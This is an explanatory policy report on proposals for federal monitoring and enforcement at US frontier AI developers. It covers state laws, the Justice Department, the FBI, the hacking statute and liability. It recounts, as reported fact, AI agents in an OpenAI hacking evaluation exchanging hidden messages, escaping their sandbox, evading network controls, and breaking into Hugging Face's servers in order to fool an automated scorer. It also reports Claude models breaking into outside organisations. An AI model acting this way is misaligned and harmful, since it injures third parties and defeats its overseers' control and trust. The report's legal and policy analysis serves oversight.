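# Proposals for federal monitoring and enforcement of safety at frontier AI developers in the United States

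## What a federal role would involve, and what exists now

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American lawmakers call them frontier developers and usually define them by the computing power they use in training, the cost of a model or their revenue. Proposals for federal monitoring and enforcement concern which part of the US government would monitor these companies, what its officials could demand, and whether they could act before a model does harm. As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled these questions in law. Three states have passed laws, the White House relies mostly on voluntary agreements, and members of Congress have proposed several competing bills.

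The subject became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### The four jobs of oversight

"Oversight" combines four jobs, and an agency can have the power to do one of them without the others.

- **Learning what developers are doing.** Officials need to know which models a company is training, how it uses them in-house and what has gone wrong. They can find out from incident reports, inspections, published documents and employees who come forward.
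- **Judging the risk.** Someone has to test a model, or read the developer's own tests critically, and decide whether a given ability is dangerous.
- **Setting requirements.** A rule might oblige developers to cut test systems off from the internet, or forbid the release of a model that fails a certain test.
- **Compelling compliance.** This takes legal force: fines, court orders, or a stop order, meaning a binding instruction to halt, restrict or withdraw a model.

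Each job is less useful without the others. An agency with the power to shut down a model can do little if it learns of the danger a month late, and a good government laboratory can do little about an alarming result if the developer is free to release the model anyway. Much of the disagreement between the proposals is over which jobs belong to government and which can stay with developers or private auditors. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California's legislature chose transparency over controls on what models may do, believing that disclosure would supply the information later policy needs. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers that approach too weak for a national law. It calls for federal agencies to have authority to set and enforce formal safety standards, partly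 because a statute with fixed terms goes out of date.

Enforcement can come before harm, through rules such as a compulsory test before release, or after it, through prosecutions, penalties and lawsuits. Enforcement after harm is easier for officials, who can work from known facts instead of forecasts, and the prospect of a large penalty may make a company careful in advance. But it depends on somebody noticing the injury and tracing it to its source, and some injuries can't be repaired. Enforcement before harm avoids these problems, but it delays models that would have turned out harmless and requires a government with enough expertise to distinguish them from dangerous ones. A duty to report incidents falls between the two, since it starts with a failure but may prevent the next one.

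### Statutes, executive orders and promises

A federal statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. It can place new duties on private companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it cannot impose a new duty on a company unless an existing statute allows it, and the next president can revoke it immediately. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company, and the promise itself carries no penalty if the company breaks it.

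Federal policy toward frontier developers has so far consisted of executive orders and voluntary commitments. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), including to test their models before release and to share information about risks. Executive Order 14110, signed that October, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industry and national defense, to require companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the Commerce Department. The companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

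President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty then lost its legal basis, because Congress had never written it into a statute. The lawyer Gabe Maldoff points out in Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026) that there was no federal AI law under Biden either, only a movement toward "guardrails".

The new administration then turned to the states. An attempt to have Congress suspend state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. GW Regulatory Studies Center's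 *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, published by the Associated Press, reported that states were increasingly legislating anyway, often with narrower bills than before, while Congress had stalled.

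### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Withholding money from a state leaves its law in force. Under the Constitution, however, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, a maximum that displaces stricter state rules even where the federal rule is weak.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot do either by executive order. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a theory that would give the executive branch more latitude. Its draft policy statement, which Broadband Breakfast also describes, would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such authority, and the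 courts have not settled the question.

Industry wants a single national rule mainly because state rules could be costly to follow and contradict one another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1 panel at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that states could define AI products differently, and that small companies might leave a state rather than pay to comply. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal lead on catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. A federal law that strict would leave little for him and Schruers to disagree about, so their dispute is over what happens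 if Congress passes something weaker.

That choice now falls to a different Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither figure reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a frontier AI statute would still need Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes. One of the leading House bills is already under revision to preempt only weaker state laws.

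### What California, New York and Illinois require

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, as does most of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026.

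The three laws share a core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the template as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All frontier developers must report certain safety incidents to state authorities. The largest must also publish a framework that sets out their safety standards. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies these as developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that take very large amounts of computing to train.

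According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, California's law sets a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law targets "catastrophic risks," which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, summarizes as incidents that injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers (Center Forward, 2026).

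New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation described that version as requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, which limits conduct as well as requiring disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order, with agreed amendments that became law in March 2026. According to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *The new frontier*.

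Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline, and developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The bill's sponsors also described a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*). Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). This duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model publicly.

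The larger novelty in Illinois is that, from January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Until now, frontier laws have relied on documents that developers write about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The attorney general alone enforces the act. The penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

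Of the four jobs, the state laws do the most for learning. They leave much of the judgment about risk to the developer, whose own framework sets the safety standards. An Illinois auditor will check compliance with the act, which is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. Even their support for learning is incomplete because, as LaRoche points out, they require a report after an incident but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

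No federal statute imposes comparable duties. In *United States*, written in late November 2026, Tam describes federal policy as largely voluntary, based on a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and a White House accord with leading companies. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or testing, but none has become law. On December 2, Keith still described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. General federal laws, including the one against hacking, apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else.

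### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 only California's law was in force. That month OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it applies to its public products. It relied instead on a "sandbox", a computing environment walled off from the internet and from the rest of the company. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions with software tools without a person directing each step. They got out of the sandbox through an internal service that let them obtain software packages.

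Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so a rule that applied only before public release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to the spring, when agents in training started leaving one another notes on the package service. By May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw an instance of disallowed access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents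 had taken administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

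Agents reached the internet again on July 8, within about a day of the restart. On July 9, another agent got around OpenAI's network controls, which had at first blocked it. Accounts usually date the escape to July 9, as does legal commentary published by Mondaq (2026), but OpenAI's timeline supports July 8 for the first outside connection.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents' reasoning records show that they considered it a likely place to find material about the test. On July 10 an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face account owners had left exposed online, and shared them with other agents. Between July 11 and July 13 agents used such credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to enter the company's production infrastructure. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and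 copied four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on July 16. It knew then that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and said the company had informed law enforcement. Staff had first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own machines.

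OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents in new test runs were gaining control of more machines. Responders began shutting down the evaluation that day. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection that day and announced it publicly on July 21.

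In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. That is accurate but incomplete, because the alert came six days after the intrusion ended and concerned OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. Forlini (2026) stressed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had not known for about a week that its agents had broken into another firm. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the prototype until July 25.

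OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received problems that were accidentally impossible to solve.

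In its July statement, OpenAI described the break-in as an attempt to steal test answers, but METR reached a different conclusion. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact, but their reasoning records showed that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place. An incident report filed within 72 hours of OpenAI making the connection would presumably have given the earlier, mistaken explanation, which is a reason to require a follow-up report as well as a quick notice.

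METR's inquiry had limits that affect how far invited reviews of this kind can substitute for a regulator. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and stated that OpenAI had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. But the agreed scope did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI alone.

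Anthropic had a similar problem. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review records of its own cybersecurity tests, and it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to the commentary in Mondaq.

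## The Justice Department, the FBI and the FTC: enforcing existing law after an incident

President Trump and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House's AI task force, maintain that existing criminal, consumer-protection and product-liability law is enough to deal with frontier developers. Attorney General Todd Blanche likewise said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone in the field who broke the criminal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the exemption from liability that he accused AI companies of seeking.

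Existing laws can be enforced without waiting for Congress or defining a frontier developer, because they are already in force and apply to companies of every size. They can also reach harms that the drafters of an AI statute might not anticipate. But enforcement mostly comes after harm, and lawmakers and courts developed these laws with other wrongdoers in mind. Enforcement is also divided among the FBI, which investigates crimes; the Justice Department, which prosecutes them; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law; and injured people, who sue under product liability law, which is mainly state law.

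### The Justice Department's task force

Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the department with a memorandum dated October 13, 2026, and announced it on November 5. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just the most advanced models.

The task force coordinates work that other parts of the department carry out. It has no legal powers of its own, since an attorney general's memorandum can organize prosecutors but cannot place new duties on companies. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum's six functions, which are to:

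- organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep its offices from running investigations that get in one another's way;
- recommend enforcement priorities that protect public safety and prevent misuse;
- act as the main contact with Clayton's task force and with other agencies;
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil lawsuits that the department itself brings;
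- write guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation."

Blanche can chair the group himself or have two designees do so, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the members represent the FBI; the Antitrust, Civil, Criminal, National Fraud Enforcement and National Security Divisions; the Solicitor General's office; and the committee that advises the attorney general. All of them come from within the department, so the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which has the government's experience of evaluating models, is not represented.

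The memorandum is mainly about people who misuse AI. It lists foreign states, international criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or "other unlawful conduct." A developer whose agents break into another company during a test could fall under "other unlawful conduct," but only if the developer has broken a law. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI did.

If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it of an AI-related matter when they open an investigation, and again before they file charges or settle. They can skip the notice in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence. The National Law Review expects this step to slow investigations and notes that it gives a company's lawyers another office in which to argue their case. The memorandum directs the task force to avoid delay, as ExecutiveGov reports, but lets it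 design the process.

The planned guidance on compliance may matter more for safety than the coordination does. When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they already consider how seriously it tried to prevent the offense. Guidance for AI developers could set out what prosecutors expect, such as properly isolating hacking tests and following up alarms. It would not be binding, but company lawyers would read it closely. The legal commentary in Mondaq already advises developers to record every decision to lower a model's safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because such a record can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Having to write down its reasons might make a company more careful, or it might only improve the company's records.

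According to ExecutiveGov, Weiss said the department also planned to improve regular reporting of AI risks and to push companies to keep their own checks on what their systems do. The department has no general authority to demand routine safety reports from a company it does not suspect of wrongdoing. It can ask for them, or it can obtain them through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a company avoids trial by accepting conditions, sometimes including an outside monitor. Such an agreement could give prosecutors several years of oversight over a developer, but they need a credible criminal charge to negotiate one.

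Trump had ordered the creation of the earlier task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum that Attorney General Pam Bondi issued on January 9, set it up and made these challenges its "sole responsibility." The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful. The new task force inherited its staff and open matters, so it now coordinates both cases against people who misuse AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it. The two jobs are legally compatible but can conflict in practice. State laws are the main source of compulsory incident reports from frontier developers, and a successful challenge to one of them would remove information that prosecutors might need.

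### What the FBI can investigate

The FBI investigates suspected federal crimes and threats to national security, but it has no general power to inspect a company's safety practices. Food and Drug Administration inspectors can visit a drug factory on a regular schedule without suspecting wrongdoing. FBI agents have no equivalent authority at AI laboratories.

The grounds that agents need depend on how far they want to go. Guidelines that the attorney general issued in 2008 divide the bureau's work into three levels:

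- **Assessment.** Agents need a legitimate purpose, such as detecting crime, but no specific evidence. They can read public material, check government records and interview people who are willing to talk.
- **Preliminary investigation.** Agents need information or an allegation that a crime may have occurred or may be about to. They can then use most methods, including grand jury subpoenas for documents.
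- **Full investigation.** Agents need specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime. They can then also seek search warrants and wiretaps.

These thresholds are low, and the break-in at Hugging Face would have met them. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and described it publicly, which is a sound basis for investigating whoever was responsible. Agents can open an investigation without first determining whether a developer is legally liable.

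The simplest way to get evidence is to ask the company for it. If it refuses, prosecutors can issue a subpoena in the name of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. They do not need probable cause. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company objecting that the material is irrelevant must show no reasonable possibility that it would help the investigation. A corporation also cannot refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. To get a search warrant, agents must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. A warrant lets them arrive unannounced and seize computers, so it suits cases where they fear someone will destroy records.

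Once the FBI suspects a crime, it has much stronger powers to obtain a developer's internal logs than METR's invited reviewers have. But those powers are for gathering evidence to prove a case, so prosecutors could demand the records of one disastrous test but would find it harder to justify demanding every safety evaluation the company has ever run. Federal rules also keep grand jury material secret, with exceptions that include some national security threats. If investigators learned from such material that several laboratories shared the same weakness in their test environments, they could not freely tell a safety agency or publish a warning.

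Enforcement also depends on the FBI's willingness to investigate. Director Kash Patel testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 15, 2026, at a hearing that was expected to be about crime policy and his own conduct (Tucker, 2026, *FBI chief Kash Patel faces off with Democrats critical of his leadership*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked him about the rogue agents. Patel called them "the new frontier," according to the Los Angeles Times, but suggested that the bureau would pursue people who created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act." He did not think it right to punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal later altered and spread.

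His example of a criminal taking a model and altering it does not fit the incidents Hawley was investigating. OpenAI itself built the prototype, lowered its safeguards and ran it, and there is no sign that anyone there intended a crime. Under Patel's approach, that case would not be a priority. Blanche's promise to investigate any violation of criminal law is broader, but it also assumes that a violation has occurred.

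The FBI had not announced an investigation of any AI developer by late September. Accounts of the Justice Department task force's launch in November do not mention one either. This is weak evidence that there was none, since the bureau usually refuses to confirm investigations.

Both agencies have lost experienced people. Justice Connection's *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche’s Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department* reports that more than 16,000 employees, including a quarter of the attorneys, have left the department under Blanche. Justice Connection campaigns against Blanche's management, and the count is its own. The figure covers the whole department, so it does not show how many computer-crime specialists remain. A March 2025 memorandum is more relevant to AI. In it, according to Justice Connection, Blanche proposed cutting staff in the offices that handle counterintelligence and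 export controls. Tucker describes sweeping firings at the FBI over the previous year of agents who had worked on investigations of Trump. Those agents were not necessarily cyber investigators, but reconstructing what 1,200 software agents did over several days takes a lot of skilled labor, and Patel himself presented his choice of targets as a matter of resources.

### Applying the hacking law to an autonomous agent

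If the FBI referred a case against a developer, prosecutors would probably turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. On June 2, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing this law against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. According to Mondaq, that includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order affects only which cases prosecutors pursue, and they must still prove every element of the offense.

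Some elements would be easy to prove. The act protects any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes almost every machine connected to the internet. Its definition of a "person" includes corporations, so a company can be a defendant, but an AI agent cannot because it is neither a human being nor a legal entity. Prosecutors would have to show that a company or one of its employees committed the prohibited act with the required state of mind.

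| Provision of section 1030 | What the defendant must have done | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond it | Obtained information |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond it, with intent to defraud | Furthered the fraud and obtained something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of code or commands, intending damage | Damage |
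| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and was reckless about damage | Damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Damage and financial loss |

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and took information, and a person who did that on purpose would be guilty under (a)(2). But as Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. According to OpenAI, its staff learned of the break-in on July 20, a week after it ended. They intended to run a hacking test against practice targets, which does not involve an intention to enter Hugging Face's systems.

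The fraud offense, (a)(4), fits even less well. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed OpenAI was using, so any deception was aimed at their own developer.

The transmission offense, (a)(5)(A), fits someone who releases a virus. Prosecutors might argue that launching the agents amounted to transmitting a program. But OpenAI launched them inside an environment it meant to be closed, and prosecutors would also have to prove that the company intended to cause damage.

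The remaining provision, (a)(5)(B), attracts the most interest because it mentions recklessness. Mondaq argues that a company could be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it tasks a highly capable model with exploiting software, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves some connection to the internet. OpenAI's own timeline supports calling this reckless, because its responders found agents in control of the package service on July 5 and the company resumed its tests two days later.

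Recklessness in this provision, however, concerns only the damage. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, as they must under (a)(2). The provision fits a hacker who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes it, but it does not clearly fit a company that lets its agents escape, however carelessly. Paragraph (a)(5)(C) requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but it also requires intentional access. Prosecutors would also have to prove damage, which the act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. The agents' changes to a private code repository would probably count, but copying files might not.

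Mondaq cites two court decisions in support of liability. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused far more damage than he planned. The court held that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a judge allowed a civil CFAA claim to proceed against the carmaker over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a customer's vehicle.

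These decisions establish that people can be responsible for what their software does after they release it, even when they didn't expect the results. But Morris released his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the car, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system chooses the target itself.

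### Whether a company is responsible for its agents

Prosecutors could try to get around the problem by treating an AI agent like an employee. Since 1909, federal courts have held companies criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their work, at least partly for the company's benefit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this comparison at a Senate hearing in late September. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident, and said the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession.

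A court could accept the comparison because a developer trains its agents, sets their goals, benefits from their work and can switch them off. Rejecting it would also let a company reduce its criminal exposure by replacing staff with software. But no court has extended the employee rule to software, and judges traditionally resolve real doubts about the scope of a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The Supreme Court read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), partly because a broad reading would have made millions of ordinary computer users criminals.

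Former officials who know the statute are divided. Kiran Raj, who worked on cybersecurity law at the Justice Department, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company. He told the Los Angeles Times that claiming the companies wanted these break-ins would be "a pretty big stretch." Leonard Bailey, who headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime chief in the Los Angeles US attorney's office, is more open to prosecution. He believes the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company.

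Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues that the companies' defense gets weaker with each incident. He told Johnson that the first company could say it did not know its agents were capable of this, but that this answer no longer works after the second, third or fourth case. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed such cases, in which their models broke into other organizations or gained unauthorized access during tests. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) also describes a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry. Independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The paper also lists reported attempts against the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

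Kajunju's argument has force, but it mainly proves recklessness rather than knowledge. A company may know that its agents sometimes break into other systems without knowing that they are breaking into a particular one. Criminal law treats someone as knowing a fact if he is practically certain of it, or if he believes it is probably true and deliberately avoids finding out. A developer that repeated a failed test with the same weak barriers, and turned off its monitoring to avoid seeing the result, might meet that standard. A developer that tried to fix the problem but did it badly probably would not.

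Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who owns a tiger and puts no lock on the cage. In American civil cases, the owner of a dangerous animal often has to pay for injuries they did not intend, but criminal hacking law has no such rule. The criminal penalties also may not deter a large developer. A corporation convicted of a federal felony generally faces a fine of up to $500,000 or twice the financial gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. Individual employees could go to prison, but prosecutors would have to prove each person's state of mind.

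### Proposed new crimes

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to remove the problem of intent by changing the law. On October 1, 2026, the two senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced the bill, but Hawley's press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, describes it as "announced." Dickinson Wright was still discussing it as a proposal on November 9.

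The bill distinguishes operators, who run agents, from developers, who build them. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense.

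Prosecutors would then no longer have to prove that anyone at the developer intended to enter the victim's computer. The case would depend on what the company knew about its agents' abilities and whether its precautions were reasonable. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing about those abilities, since it was running a test designed to measure hacking ability. The trial would have focused on whether a sandbox with a working route to the internet was reasonable, and whether it was reasonable to restart after agents had taken over the package service.

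The rule for operators is less clear, because the published description refers to the agent acting "recklessly," and a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software. Hawley explained his position more clearly in a newspaper article summarized in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wrote that companies should be liable when they design agents recklessly, and users when they deploy them recklessly. He predicted that developers would pay more attention to training if they knew they would be held responsible for the results.

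Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would solve the problem, because hacking law is supposed to be neutral between technologies. A "reason to know" standard also raises a question of fairness. It is common in civil cases, but it is a low bar for sending someone to prison, especially while engineers do not agree on what reasonable containment of an AI agent involves. A safety standard from a technical agency would help courts, but the bill's published description does not mention one. Without it, juries would set the standard case by case, after the harm has occurred.

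Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract can decide which company pays compensation, but it cannot transfer criminal guilt. A business that rented an agent could therefore be prosecuted as its operator and have no right to recover its losses from the developer.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed making it a crime to develop superintelligence, even if the system has harmed no one. The law would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a company to know when it was about to commit the crime. A hacking case has an identifiable victim and date, but nobody agrees on the point at which a model becomes superintelligent, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A court might well strike down a criminal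 ban with no measurable threshold as too vague, and a ban based on computing power could miss a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

### Suing the developer

The administration's position also depends on civil lawsuits, where the plaintiff needs less evidence than a prosecutor and often does not have to prove intent. The CFAA lets victims sue, and Mondaq describes this as a possible route to damages on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. But the victim has to prove a violation of the act, which again raises the question of whether the access was intentional. A developer would also rely heavily on the same subsection's bar on claims for the negligent design of software.

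Product liability looks more promising, and Hawley has made it his main theme. He told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that a company that makes a faulty product must pay for the harm it causes (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Yet courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over alleged defects in its app, but that ruling does not bind other courts. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, have sponsored a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, to classify AI systems as products, which existing law does not clearly do (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

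Even with that change, product liability would fit the Hugging Face incident poorly. It generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, and OpenAI had never offered the research prototype to anyone. Many states also bar plaintiffs from using product-liability law to recover purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Ordinary negligence would fit better, because it requires only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Limits on recovering financial losses can apply there too. A lawsuit would let the victim demand internal documents, but the victim has to know whom to sue, and two of the three organizations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

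### The FTC's powers and its 2026 inquiry

Of the three agencies, only the FTC regularly supervises how companies run their internal systems. Its main authority is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

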